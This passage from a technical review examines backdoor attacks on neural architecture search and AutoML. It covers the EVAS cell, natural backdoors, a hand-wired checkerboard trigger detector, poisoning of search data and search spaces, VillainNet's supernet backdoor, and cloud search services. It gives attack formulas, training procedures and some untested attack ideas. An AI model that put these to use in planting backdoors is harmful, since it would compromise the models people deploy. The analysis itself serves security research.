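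In both outliers, the two connections into node 2 (0→2 and 1→2) carry the same kind of convolution. When one is 1-by-1 and the other 3-by-3, and the rest of the cell stays the same, the ASR falls below 60%. But the pattern disappears if 0→1 changes to a 1-by-1 convolution. The cells with matching convolutions then have ASRs of 52.6% and 64.2%, and the mixed cells have 62.0% and 63.2%. It is easy to find a pattern in 32 numbers after the fact, so this one would need a test on new training runs.

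### A precise shortcut or variation between runs

Pang and colleagues hypothesise that certain combinations of 1-by-1 and 3-by-3 convolutions create shortcuts in the architecture that recognise trigger patterns. Under this hypothesis, the two outliers happen to have the right combination, and a single swap breaks it. Such a sharp effect is possible because operations in a network interact. Pang and colleagues leave the causes to further work.

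The other possibility is that the ASR varies between training runs, because the target network and the generator both start from random weights, and the generator may sometimes find a much better way to fool the network. With one run per cell, a high ASR could be due to either a lucky run or a vulnerable structure.

The paper accidentally provides some evidence on this point. Its description implies that the EVAS cell is one of the 32 versions, but none of them has the 81.51% ASR that Pang and colleagues report for the cell elsewhere. The cell's clean accuracy of 94.26% matches only the most vulnerable version, which has an ASR of 87.05%. If they are the same cell, two measurements of its ASR differ by 5.5 points.

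A second cell seems to appear twice. One of the 25 cells that Pang and colleagues used to check their score matches the EVAS cell except for a 1-by-1 convolution on 0→1, so it is the same as the first swap in the table above. Its ASR is 46.76% in one experiment and 52.56% in the other, a difference of 5.8 points. If Pang and colleagues used all 10,000 test images, the choice of images would account for only about half a point, so the difference must come from the runs or their settings.

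The standard deviation of a single measurement is about 4 points, a rough estimate from only two pairs. This is close to the standard deviation of 4.8 points among the 30 less vulnerable cells, so most of the differences among those cells could be chance. An effect of 3 or 5 points from the choice of convolution would therefore be hard to detect.

The two outliers are harder to attribute to chance. The cell at 87.05% is almost 29 points, or about six standard deviations, above the average of the 30. Ordinary variation would almost never produce a gap that large. Chance could explain it only if runs usually give similar results but occasionally give a very different one, as might happen if a generator sometimes produces an unusually effective trigger.

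Three results suggest that the EVAS cell is more vulnerable than its neighbours, but each has a weakness. Both measurements of its ASR on CIFAR-10 were above 80%, but their identical clean accuracy suggests that they used the same trained network, which may have had unusual weights. The cell also had a higher ASR than ResNet18 on two other datasets with new weights and new generators, but its lead on CIFAR-100 was only 7.4 points, not much more than the gap between the repeated measurements. Its ASR was also the highest after retraining, but an unusually good generator would also have done well against the retrained network. Pang and colleagues call the cell a sample of what EVAS finds, but they do not explain how they chose it or report the results of other searches.

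Repeated runs would mostly settle whether the most vulnerable cell's high ASR comes from its structure or from chance. An experimenter could train that cell and its five neighbours ten times each, with new random weights and a newly fitted generator every time. If the structure creates a shortcut, the cell's ASR should exceed 80% in nearly every run, while its neighbours should stay near 55%. If lucky runs explain the result, all six cells should have similar averages, with occasional high values. An intermediate result is also possible. If the cell averaged 65%, for example, it would be more vulnerable than its neighbours, but the result would not support a precise shortcut.

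That takes 60 networks and 60 generators, far fewer than the 900 of each that Pang and colleagues trained to test their score. They retrained the EVAS cell with a new seed but attacked it only with the old generator. Fitting a new generator to the retrained network would have given a second independent measurement. No other group appears to have published such a repeat.

Pang and colleagues looked for signs of the vulnerability in how the networks process images. They ran Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that most influence a prediction, on 100 clean images and measured how much the heatmaps of different networks overlapped. The three NATS-Bench cells had overlaps of about 0.60 to 0.64 with each other, where 1 means identical regions, and 0.52 to 0.54 with ResNet18. The EVAS cell did not stand out from the random cells. This doesn't rule out a shortcut, because one that only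 triggers activate might not show up on clean images. But heatmaps of two triggered images assigned to the same target class highlighted different features, which fits many separate ways of fooling the network at least as well as it fits one shortcut.

### Backdoor or adversarial weakness

ResNet18's results make it difficult to call the EVAS cell's behaviour a backdoor. Nobody searched for a trigger-sensitive version of ResNet18 or tampered with its training, but it still classified 59.7% of the generator's triggered images as the target class. Most of the EVAS cell's ASR on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from a weakness that ordinary image classifiers share. The search may have added the other 21.8 points. A buyer who replaced the EVAS cell with ResNet18 would still have a model with a 59.7% ASR.

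The attacker's position also resembles that of someone making adversarial examples. With an ordinary backdoor, the attacker has a secret trigger that works on the victim's model without further study of that model. EVAS provides no such secret, because anyone with the same access as the attacker can fit a generator too. The attacker's only advantage is knowing that the architecture is a good target.

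*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) presents a way to attack a poisoned classifier without the original trigger or the training data. The attacker makes adversarial examples for a smoothed version of the classifier. A person then looks at these examples and picks out colours or cuts out pieces that can serve as new triggers. Poisoning therefore leaves the classifier open to attack by anyone with access to it. This also weakens the distinction between backdoors and adversarial weakness, but unlike in EVAS, someone trained the classifier to respond to a trigger.

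The experiments show only that the network is more sensitive to generated triggers than some others. The arguments for still calling this a "backdoor" concern the attacker's plan and tools, not the network. The attacker chooses the architecture on purpose, before the victim trains anything. The generator is more convenient than most adversarial attacks because it can process a new image without a new optimisation, and in the retraining test it worked against a network it had never been fitted to.

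Pang and colleagues do not report two measurements that would help separate the explanations. The first is the ASR of an ordinary evasion attack, such as PGD, on the 32 versions of the cell. If the same two cells stood out, they would be weak against adversarial inputs in general, but if they stood out only against the generator, that would support the idea of a trigger-specific shortcut. The second is how often a trigger made for one image works on a different image. A network with a general shortcut for trigger patterns might respond to the trigger on both images, while triggers that exploit each image separately should fail on other images. The triggers' success at avoiding detection does not help separate the explanations, since the same kind of trigger also avoided detection on ResNet18.

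### How much of the image the trigger may change

A targeted attack becomes easier as the attacker changes more of the image, so the EVAS attack success rate is hard to interpret without a limit on the trigger.

The *dynamic* page of trojanvision, the software that Pang and colleagues published, documents an input-aware attack with a default mask density of 0.032. Four of the attack's other defaults match the published EVAS settings: 25 epochs for training the mask generator, a weight of 1 for a term that rewards varied triggers, and 0.1 for both the share of triggered images and the share of images that carry another image's trigger. EVAS therefore probably used a mask density of 0.032 as well, although the match does not prove it.

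At that density, a mask that replaces pixels completely would cover about 33 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, nearly four times the area of a 3-by-3 patch. The generator can put those pixels wherever they do the most damage and give each one any colour. The PGD attack in the 2021 experiments could change every pixel, but by at most 8/255 of its range. Neither limit is stricter in general, and a network that resists one kind of change may be vulnerable to the other.

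The default settings come from an attack in which the attacker trains the classifier together with the generator. The classifier then learns to respond to matching triggers but not to those made for other images. In EVAS, the victim has already trained the classifier on clean data, so the attacker can train only the generator. The ASRs are consistent with a fixed classifier, since one trained to respond to the triggers would normally reach an ASR close to 100%. Anyone repeating the experiment should still first check that the classifier's weights stay fixed while the generator trains. If they changed in the original experiment, the results would not show a vulnerability to triggers after clean training.

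Measuring the ASR at several mask sizes would also be useful. The curves for the EVAS cell and ResNet18 must meet at both ends, because no trigger can work when no change is allowed and every accurate classifier will fail when the whole image can be changed. The gap of 21.8 points at one intermediate size might be much smaller at another size, or larger for small triggers, which matter most to an attacker who wants to avoid notice.

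### Backdoors in networks that nobody attacked

Other research makes ResNet18's high ASR less surprising. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao and colleagues searched 56 models downloaded from the internet for triggers that already worked, which they call natural backdoors. They found 315, with at least one in every model.

Some of the natural backdoors were very effective. A patch covering 0.9% of the image, about 22 by 22 pixels, made a standard VGG16 network assign 93.8% of the ImageNet validation images to one class. By comparison, a patch planted in a poisoned ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the image. In a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues also changed the frequencies that make up an image instead of its pixels,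 which no attack in their collection had done, and achieved an average attack success rate of 89.4% on 20 models.

In an example especially close to EVAS, Tao and colleagues found an input-specific trigger for DenseNet-161, a hand-designed network with ordinary training. A fixed function computed the trigger's position and pattern from each image, and the trigger covered about 6% of the image. It made the network label all the cat images in the test as birds. The test used only one starting class, so this 100% success rate is not comparable with the ASRs for EVAS. But the result shows that a generated trigger can work extremely well on a network that no attacker designed.

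The method for finding such triggers is almost the same as the preparation stage of EVAS. Tao and colleagues also train one function for the mask and another for the pattern against the finished model. Unlike Pang and colleagues, they state how they restrict the trigger. The training loss includes the penalty

$$k\left(\frac{\text{size of the change}}{\beta}\right)^b,$$

where $\beta$ is the limit, $k$ is a constant and $b$ is greater than 1. Suppose $b = 10$. A change of half the permitted size adds about $0.001k$ to the loss, a change at the limit adds $k$, and a change of twice the limit adds $1{,}024k$. The functions therefore learn to stay near or below the limit.

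Tao and colleagues also offer a definition that could settle the dispute about the word. A model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on normal inputs and someone can find one transformation that makes it assign most images to a target class without changing what a person sees in them. The transformation may produce a different pattern for every image, but it has to be the same function throughout, which excludes attacks that compute a separate change for each image. Under this definition, a vulnerability counts whether or not anyone planted it.

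The EVAS cell would probably meet the definition, because its generator is a single function. But ResNet18 and even the random cells might meet it too, depending on the attack success rate it requires. By this standard, EVAS searches for an architecture in which a common vulnerability is worse, rather than introducing a backdoor into a safe one.

Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors come mainly from the composition of the dataset, and partly from the architecture and training procedure. This fits the EVAS results better than a purely architectural explanation. If the data contain features that a small pattern can imitate, every network trained on the data will be somewhat vulnerable, and triggers will often survive retraining. Architecture could still affect how strongly a network responds to those features.

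The weakness may also be repairable. Tao and colleagues retrained models using the natural triggers they had found, which removed the backdoors with an accuracy loss below 2%. They say ordinary training against small adversarial changes has little effect, because a trigger may change some pixels much more than such training covers. Nobody appears to have tried their method on the EVAS cell. If it removed the cell's disadvantage, a buyer could keep the architecture and change the training. If the cell stayed weaker than its neighbours after the same treatment, the case for a structural cause would be much stronger.

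### A trigger detector built by hand

A real trigger detector behaves differently from the EVAS cell. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar and colleagues wired one into a network by hand, connecting the original image to a pooling layer near the end and changing that layer to respond to a 3-by-3 checkerboard.

The detector multiplies one score for white pixels by another for black pixels. With pixel values $x$ from −1 for black to 1 for white, and with the constants from a simpler version of the attack, the formula is

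$$A = \text{avg}\left[(e^{x} - 1)^{10}\right] \times \text{avg}\left[(e^{-x} - 1)^{10}\right],$$

where each average covers a 3-by-3 region. A white pixel contributes about 224 to the first average and 0.01 to the second, and a black pixel does the reverse. In a checkerboard with five white and four black pixels, the averages are about 125 and 100, so $A$ is about 12,400. In an entirely white region, it is only about 2.3, and in a medium grey one it is zero. The layer adds $A$ to its normal output. A checkerboard therefore swamps the signal from the rest of the network.

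This formula contains no learned weights, so training cannot overwrite it. The later layers can sometimes learn to cancel its effect, especially if the detector often fires on clean images, which is why Bober-Irizar and colleagues made the trigger so specific. They tested the design on VGG-11 with CIFAR-10, training 50 models and reporting the one with the best result, as an attacker could. The checkerboard lowered that model's accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%, the level of random guessing, while an unmodified VGG-11 fell only from 81.4% to 77.8%. In a separate test, the checkerboard still reduced accuracy to chance after a victim discarded the weights and retrained the architecture on face images.

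In the hand-built attack, the unmodified network barely reacted to the trigger, so almost the entire effect came from the change to the architecture. In the EVAS experiment, by contrast, the unmodified networks had ASRs of 47% to 60% on CIFAR-10. The hand-built attack also used the same small checkerboard on every image and did not need to be fitted to the trained model, so the attacker could publish the architecture, wait for a victim to train it, and apply the pattern without seeing the weights.

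EVAS has one advantage for the attacker, who can choose the target class. The checkerboard in these experiments only makes the network fail, because the designer doesn't know how the later layers will respond after training. Bober-Irizar and colleagues say a targeted version needs components that treat the classes differently. Success is also easier when any wrong answer counts, so the fall to 10% accuracy cannot be compared directly with an ASR of 81.5%.

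Their design requires a direct connection to the image because, once an image has passed through several convolutions with unknown weights, the designer can no longer predict what a trigger will look like. The same limit applies to EVAS. Its cell has no separate path to the original image, and five of its six connections are convolutions whose weights are set by the victim's training, so its designer could not have built in a response to a particular pattern. At most, the wiring could make it easier for training to produce a network that some generator can exploit.

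The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* overlooks this difference. It says that the malicious logic in an architectural backdoor lies dormant until a trigger activates it, and that AutoML and architecture search pipelines hide such logic in complex structures. It cites Pang and colleagues for its category of backdoors from architecture search. That description fits the checkerboard detector but is wrong for EVAS. The EVAS cell is a small graph of convolutions and a skip connection, all of which are active when the network classifies ordinary images, and removing any of them would change how the network handles clean data.

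The survey's explanation of why such backdoors persist doesn't fit the EVAS cell either. It attributes their persistence to fixed wiring, which doesn't depend on weights, and cites an experiment in which such a backdoor kept an ASR of 96.2% after clean retraining on ImageNet. When Pang and colleagues retrained the EVAS cell, its ASR fell from 81.5% to 64.6%, so its vulnerability depended partly on the weights.

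## Attacks on the search data, the search space and shared weights

EVAS changes only the score that a search uses to rank candidate architectures. A search also needs training and test data, a list of operations for building the candidates and, in supernet methods, weights that the candidates share. Researchers have attacked all three. The attacks on the data and the list of operations were meant only to lower accuracy and used no trigger. The attack on shared weights planted a working backdoor, but a buyer can remove it by retraining the network from scratch on clean data, because the backdoor is in the weights.

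### Poisoning the search data

DARTS chooses operations by their effect on the loss, so images that distort the loss might also distort the choice. Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* by altering some of the CIFAR-10 images that DARTS searches on, to try to make it return a poor architecture.

They first measured how bad a DARTS cell can get. They reversed the sign of the loss, so that the search looked for the worst cell instead of the best, and called this an anti-search. After clean training, the resulting networks averaged 93.46% accuracy, compared with 97.20% for ordinary DARTS and 96.88% for five random cells. The worst cell had no convolutions and consisted almost entirely of pooling. A data poisoner who did as much damage as the anti-search would therefore lower the victim's accuracy by less than 4 percentage points.

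The attacker in this experiment knows exactly how the search works and can change 1%, 5% or 10% of the 50,000 training images. The attack is clean-label, meaning that every image keeps its correct label and changes too little for a person to notice. Each pixel value may move by at most 16, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker adjusts the pixels to lower this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \sum_{\text{other operations}} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha} \;-\; \sum_{\text{convolutions}} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha}$$

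Gradient descent raises an $\alpha$ when its slope is negative. Suppose a connection has only two candidates, a convolution with a slope of −0.3 and a pooling operation with a slope of 0.3. DARTS will raise the convolution's share, and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is $0.3 - (-0.3) = 0.6$. If the attacker can alter the image until the slopes are 0.1 for the convolution and −0.1 for pooling, $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ falls to −0.2 and the image makes DARTS raise pooling's share instead.

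The slopes also depend on the supernet's weights, which the attacker can't know in advance. Coalson and colleagues therefore prepared the images against supernets they had trained themselves, using either one supernet or six saved at different stages of training. For comparison, they tried random noise of the same size and random wrong labels. In every case they ran DARTS on the poisoned data and then trained the chosen architecture on clean data, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the architecture. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

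| Poison | 1% of images | 5% | 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crafted, one supernet | 97.03% | 97.26% | 97.12% |
| Crafted, six supernets | 97.07% | 97.07% | 97.18% |
| Random noise | 97.15% | 97.19% | 97.06% |
| Random wrong labels | 97.05% | 96.20% | 96.37% |

The crafted images had no significant effect at any budget and did no better than random noise. Wrong labels had more effect, and at budgets of 5% and 10% the searched cells were worse on average than the random ones. The worst searched cell had a single convolution and otherwise only skip connections. But the loss was only about one point, and doubling the number of wrong labels didn't increase it.

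Coalson and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The crafted images probably fit the attacker's supernets too closely to work on the victim's. The clean images, which make up at least 90% of the data, also counteract them by steering the search towards useful operations. The way DARTS splits the training images may be a third reason. It adjusts $\alpha$ on one half and trains the weights on the other, so crafted images in the half used for the weights could influence $\alpha$ only indirectly.

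Nobody appears to have tried poisoning a search to get a backdoor-prone cell, but this result doesn't rule it out. The poison conflicts with the clean images here because it is meant to lower accuracy, which a backdoor attacker doesn't want to do. Single swaps in the EVAS cell changed the ASR sharply while accuracy barely moved, so the clean images may not push the search strongly towards the safer version. But the attacker would have to make the search prefer particular operations that raise trigger sensitivity, and no single operation accounted for the sensitivity of the EVAS cell.

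It is also not known whether the cells from the wrong-label searches are easier to backdoor. The evidence on skip connections is mixed, and Coalson and colleagues measured only accuracy.

### Adding bad operations to the search space

An attacker who can't change the data may still be able to edit the list of operations. Saxena, Wu and Jain (2021) did this to ENAS in *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search*. In ENAS, a small recurrent network called the controller picks an operation for each layer of a candidate, and is trained by reinforcement learning to make picks that lead to high validation accuracy. All candidates share weights. The clean list has five entries: the identity operation, two sizes of convolution and two kinds of pooling.

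Saxena and colleagues added many copies of operations that are useless or harmful:

- more identity operations, which do nothing;
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, which drowns out the data;
- dropout with probability 1, which sets every value to zero during training;
- transposed convolutions, which normally serve to enlarge an image.

The copies matter because the controller starts out choosing more or less at random. With 300 bad entries and five good ones, it picks a bad one 98% of the time. The networks in the experiment had 12 layers, so about 82% of the first candidates would contain only bad operations ($(300/305)^{12} \approx 0.82$). The controller also treats every copy as a separate option, so it may learn to avoid one copy without learning to avoid the other 299.

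The table gives test error on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The clean search space gave 25.3%, and guessing would give 90%.

| Added operation | 6 entries | 36 | 120 | 300 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Identity | 30.9% | 41.3% | 52.4% | 68.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 46.7% | 73.8% | 84.4% | 85.5% |
| Dropout | 37.6% | 51.9% | 71.2% | 84.3% |
| Transposed convolutions | 22.4% | 37.2% | 63.9% | 64.1% |
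| Mixture of all four | 33.7% | 56.0% | 79.0% | 70.1% |

Noise did the most damage at every size. Six transposed convolutions seem to have helped slightly, which suggests that a difference of about 3 points can arise by chance.

Saxena and colleagues also looked for a smaller attack, since 300 extra entries would be easy to notice. They added only two operations, a dropout layer with probability 1 and a "stretched" convolution, and the error rose to 90.0%. They compare this with a clean error of 19.8% rather than 25.3% and don't explain the difference between the baselines, but it is too small to affect the conclusion.

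It's less clear why two operations did more harm than 300. The stretched convolution is a 3-by-3 filter whose nine weights are spaced 50 pixels apart. On a 32-pixel image, only the centre weight ever falls on the image, so the operation acts as a harmless 1-by-1 convolution. Six copies of it alone gave an error of 42.9%, and six dropout layers alone gave 37.6%. Saxena and colleagues mention that full dropout can produce invalid numbers. A network whose outputs are all invalid would give every image the same label and get exactly 90% of a balanced ten-class test wrong. If that happened, the attack crashed the training run rather than steering the search.

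The larger attacks may also have harmed the architecture less than the table suggests. The option for training one fixed architecture is off in the listed settings, so the errors probably come from networks that still used the shared weights. When the controller rarely picks a good operation, that operation's weights get little training. Some of the error would then disappear if the victim trained the chosen architecture from scratch, as Coalson and colleagues did.

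These attacks make the search fail so visibly that the victim would investigate, and they don't produce a backdoor. The copying trick might suit a backdoor attacker better. A controller can learn to avoid noise and dropout because they lower its reward, but an operation that works like a normal convolution on clean images and misbehaves only on a trigger would not lower it. With 20 copies of such an operation next to five clean ones, the controller would start by picking it 80% of the time, and training on accuracy would do little to change that. Nobody appears to have built such an operation and put it through a search.

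### Hiding a backdoor in one part of a supernet

DARTS discards the supernet's weights after the search, but other systems deploy them. Once-for-All (OFA), a framework from 2020, trains a supernet with up to $10^{19}$ subnetworks, each of which can run without further training. A phone maker can pick one subnetwork for each model of phone, or a device can switch between subnetworks while it runs. For example, a car might use a slow, accurate one in a storm and a faster one in sunshine. Training a supernet often takes more than 1,000 GPU hours, so many users download one that someone else trained.

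*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) plants a backdoor that works in one chosen subnetwork and stays mostly inactive in the others. The attacker controls the supernet's training, for example as the supplier, an insider or someone who has broken into the training servers. The attacker must also know how the device selects its subnetwork.

Ordinary poisoning doesn't confine a backdoor to the target subnetwork. Oygenblik and colleagues added a small square to 10% of the images in a German traffic sign dataset and fine-tuned the whole supernet for 10 epochs. Almost every subnetwork they sampled then had an ASR near 100%, so a defender could find the backdoor by testing almost any of them. When they fine-tuned only the target subnetwork, most of the larger subnetworks still had an ASR above 50%, because they share many of its weights.

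VillainNet trains the target and the other subnetworks toward opposite answers on the same triggered images. Each training step works as follows:

1. The target subnetwork classifies a batch of triggered images, and the attacker computes its loss for the attacker's label $t$.
2. The attacker draws another subnetwork at random, gives it the same images and computes its loss for the correct label $y$.
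3. The attacker measures the distance $\delta$ between the two subnetworks, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. The attacker updates the shared weights to reduce the weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\delta\,\ell(f_{other}(x'), y) + p_1\,\ell(f_{target}(x'), t)$$

The main experiments set the constant $p_1$ to 3. The first term of the paper's formula uses clean images, but its algorithm uses triggered images there. The algorithm makes more sense, because training on clean images alone wouldn't teach the other subnetworks to ignore the trigger.

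The distance lets the attacker control how far the backdoor spreads. A device is unlikely to pick one exact subnetwork out of $10^{19}$, so the attacker may want similar ones to respond too. One version of $\delta$ is the difference in computation between two subnetworks, divided by the range across the supernet. In the smaller supernet, based on MobileNetV3, subnetworks take between 123 and 445 million arithmetic operations per pass. If the target takes 230 million, a subnetwork that takes 214 million has a distance of $16/322 \approx 0.05$, and the largest has a distance of $215/322 \approx 0.67$. If both have a loss of 2 on the triggered images, the first adds 0.1 to the sum and the second adds 1.34, so training pushes much harder to remove the backdoor from the largest.

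A second version, the edit distance, counts differences in depth and width. The third is the fraction of the target's parameters that the other subnetwork also uses. This measures similarity rather than distance, so it reverses the weighting and gives the most weight to the subnetworks closest to the target, which are also the ones a backdoor spreads to most easily.

### How well the supernet backdoor stayed hidden

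Oygenblik and colleagues attacked six target subnetworks in each of two supernets, on CIFAR-10 and on the traffic signs. Across these 24 experiments, the target's ASR ranged from 75.0% to 99.9%. Its clean accuracy was 80% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and 94% to 96% on the traffic signs.

In each experiment they also checked the smallest, a medium and the largest subnetwork. Those that weren't the target usually had an ASR close to guessing, with two clear exceptions, both in the ResNet-based supernet on CIFAR-10. One attack also gave the smallest subnetwork an ASR of 99.4%, and another gave the largest an ASR of 72.3%. In the second case, the largest subnetwork was at a distance of about 0.5 from the target, and the medium one was closer but had an ASR of only 1.7%, so distance evidently doesn't reliably predict where the backdoor will spread.

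To study the spread more closely, they sampled 1,000 other subnetworks from the MobileNetV3 supernet after each of 12 attacks on the traffic signs. Each table cell gives the target's ASR, then the highest ASR in the sample.

| Distance in the loss | Smallest as target | Medium as target | Largest as target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94.3% / 65.4% | 95.9% / 82.1% | 97.4% / 44.9% |
| Computation | 76.3% / 19.7% | 91.5% / 46.1% | 80.6% / 8.5% |
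| Edit distance | 81.5% / 20.9% | 89.1% / 37.7% | 88.6% / 14.5% |
| Shared parameters | 83.1% / 18.3% | 92.2% / 38.6% | 99.4% / 11.1% |

An unpoisoned supernet had an average ASR of 3.3%, so the attack accounts for almost all of the target's 99.4% in the last cell. This is a much clearer backdoor than the one claimed for the EVAS cell.

Oygenblik and colleagues conclude that a defender would have to test 66 random subnetworks on average to detect the attack, and 250 in the hardest case. A few hard cases raise the average well above the median, which is about 30 across the 12 attacks. These figures are also expected values, and a defender who wanted to be more certain of detection would have to test more. In the hardest case, 4 of the 1,000 sampled subnetworks counted as detectable, so a defender would have to test about 750 to have a 95% chance of drawing one.

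A bigger problem is the low threshold for calling a subnetwork detectable. Its ASR only has to be more than two standard deviations above the average of the unpoisoned supernet. When the largest subnetwork was the target and $\delta$ measured computation, the standard deviation was about 0.4 points, so an ASR of just over 4% was enough. The experimenters could measure such a small rise because they had the trigger. A real defender has to find the trigger first and would probably learn nothing from a subnetwork in which it fails 95% of the time. Random testing is therefore likely to work worse than the figure of 66 suggests.

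However, a defender who knows which subnetworks the device will use can test exactly those instead of testing at random. In the car example, there are three. The attack is hardest to find when the device chooses among very many subnetworks, but then the attacker also has more trouble predicting the choice.

The attack can be delicate to train. In an appendix to *VillainNet*, raising $p_1$ from 1 to 5 with the medium subnetwork as the target cut the average ASR of 100 random subnetworks from 19.6% to 4.5%, while the target's stayed at 97% or more. This fall is surprising because a larger $p_1$ puts more weight on planting the backdoor and relatively less on keeping it out of other subnetworks. The appendix attributes it to a sharper boundary around the target. The average didn't fall steadily, and rose from 7.3% to 12.5% between $p_1 = 2$ and $p_1 = 3$. At $p_1 = 5$, training failed completely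 when the largest subnetwork was the target.

All the experiments used small images and supernets built on OFA, and no one appears to have published an independent replication. But the computation required would not deter many attackers, since the complete evaluation took about 100 hours on an academic cluster with eight GPUs.

VillainNet also differs from EVAS and search-space poisoning, which influence the architecture the victim gets. It works only if the victim, or the victim's device, happens to select a poisoned subnetwork. An attacker who could also influence that selection would have a stronger attack, but Oygenblik and colleagues didn't test one.

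### Altered rewards and tampered search code

The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* lists three ways to plant a backdoor through AutoML. An attacker can alter the reward that the search maximises, put modules with hidden triggers into the search space, or change the search code so that it inserts a conditional shortcut into the architecture. The survey cites only work by Pang and colleagues for these methods, and that work demonstrates only one of the three.

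EVAS attacks the reward by replacing the usual score, whereas the survey describes adding a malicious term to it. The survey also describes a dormant subgraph, which nobody has obtained by altering a reward.

The second category, seeded modules, has no working example. EVAS searched the NATS-Bench space as published, and the operations that Saxena and colleagues added to ENAS contained no trigger. Building such a module would be harder than the survey's short description suggests. Like the checkerboard detector by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, it would need a direct connection to the original image. An ordinary cell doesn't have one, so the attacker would have to add it too, which would make the tampering easier to spot.

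Inserted shortcuts are the most plausible of the untested ideas because they don't depend on the search. Tampered code could let the search run normally, then add the checkerboard detector, with its own connection to the image, to the resulting architecture. The survey also describes an attack by Qi and colleagues that inserts a tiny malicious subnetwork into a finished model by overwriting a few of its filters. On ImageNet, it reached an ASR above 99% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2%. Nobody appears to have built either attack into an AutoML tool and tested it on a user, but building it in would take only ordinary programming.

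## What outsourcing and automation expose in practice

How much these attacks matter to a company depends on what it gets from others. The company can copy a published architecture and train it, pay a cloud service to run a search, receive a trained model from such a service, or let a language model propose and test architectures.

| Arrangement | Who controls the structure | Who controls the training data | Who controls the weights | Who holds the search record | Demonstrated attacks that fit |
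|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a published architecture | Publisher | Buyer | Buyer | Publisher, if anyone kept it | EVAS, hand-built trigger detector |
| Buying a search | Buyer sets the options, service proposes candidates | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer and service | EVAS if someone alters the score, added operations if someone alters the search space |
| Receiving a trained model | Service | Buyer | Service | Service, which may share some of it | TrojanNN and other attacks on weights |
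| Using a language-model agent | Agent, within limits the user sets | User | User | User, if the agent's runs are logged | Hand-built trigger detector, if someone gets it into the agent's code |

Researchers demonstrated these attacks in their own experiments, not against a commercial service, so matching the attacks to each arrangement is an inference from what the attacker would need to control.

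### Why a supplier of weights can ignore the architecture

A supplier who delivers a trained model can plant a backdoor directly in the weights. TrojanNN worked on all seventeen networks in the 2021 comparison, and more reliably than the triggers fitted to the EVAS cell, so such a supplier would gain little from searching for a vulnerable architecture.

Weight backdoors can also be very hard to find. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* cites a result by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker can edit weights so that they are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones, meaning that no efficient test can tell them apart. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that every image classifier can hide a backdoor this well, but it does mean that full access to the weights doesn't guarantee safety.

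If the buyer discards the weights and retrains the network, a backdoor in the architecture can outlast one in the weights. In Langford and colleagues' ImageNet retraining experiment, which the survey cites, the architectural backdoor survived, but the attack success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. An attacker who expects the buyer to retrain therefore has a reason to tamper with the architecture. A hand-built detector suits this purpose better than EVAS, which lost some of its effect after retraining, but the detector is easier for an auditor to spot.

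An architecture-only attack makes more sense for someone with limited access, such as someone who publishes a code repository or contributes to a widely reused search space, than for a cloud provider. Even when customers run their own training code in the cloud, the provider owns the machines and could in principle change the weights, so a dishonest provider would not need to attack through the architecture.

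A network can still be backdoored in other ways even if its user trains it. ImpNet, another attack in the survey, adds a trigger detector when a compiler translates the finished model into code for a particular device. Reviewing the original source code or testing clean accuracy would not reveal it. This attack could affect all four arrangements.

Hosted models carry a further risk because a server often processes several users' requests in one batch. Küchler and colleagues showed that a tampered architecture can leak one user's output to another user in the same batch, or change that output. After planting the backdoor, the attacker needs only ordinary access to the service, and the victim's input needs no trigger.

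### What a purchased search looks like

Google sells architecture search as a separate product, which it describes in Google Cloud's *About Agent Platform Vertex AI Neural Architecture Search*. It works as follows:

1. The customer supplies labelled data, a search space, training code and a reward, which is the score for ranking candidates. Google also offers ready-made search spaces and training code.
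2. Google's controller, the program that runs the search, sends a proposed architecture to each of several training containers.
3. Each container builds its architecture, trains it briefly and reports the reward.
4. The controller uses the rewards to choose the next proposals.
5. The customer fully trains about ten of the best candidates.

A search typically takes about 2,000 trials to converge. In Google's example of a customer's own project, the search costs about $7,400, full training of ten candidates about $2,400, and designing the short training task about $2,880, for a total of $12,680. The search alone uses 6,000 GPU hours, the same as 31 full training runs.

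Pang and colleagues argue that people will use architectures found by others because searching takes so much computation. A company can afford $12,680, so these prices alone don't force it to copy. But Google recommends having an in-house team that understands which parts of an architecture to vary, and advises customers to try conventional tuning first. For many buyers, copying a published network will still be much easier. Google lists NASNet and EfficientNet among the successes of its search technique, and anyone who uses them relies on a search that someone else ran. NASNet was one of the searched networks that Pang and colleagues found easier to backdoor, while EfficientNet did comparatively well in the evasion tests by Devaguptapu and colleagues.

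Buying a search does not avoid the accidental weakness. Google Cloud's *Best practices and suggested workflow* gives an example in which each trial takes about one-thirtieth of the full training time. If early judging favours architectures that learn fast, as Shu and colleagues argue, this service should favour them too. Fully training ten finalists can change their ranking, but it cannot bring back a slow-learning architecture that the search has already rejected.

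The customer does control the reward, and Google allows any custom metric, so the customer could include a measure of how easily an attacker can fool each candidate. Fitting a trigger generator to 2,000 networks would add a lot of computation, though. An attacker who can edit the customer's training code can also change the reward, which is essentially what EVAS does.

A tampered controller would have less power, because it only proposes architectures while the customer's code scores them. It could keep proposing a trigger-sensitive architecture the attacker had found in advance, but that architecture would still need a high reward. That may not be hard to achieve, since the EVAS cell was almost as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the best cell in its search space. If the customer used a custom search space, the attacker would first have to learn what options it contained.

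Google's service doesn't use a supernet, so the backdoor that VillainNet hides in shared weights does not apply to it.

### Which AutoML services remain

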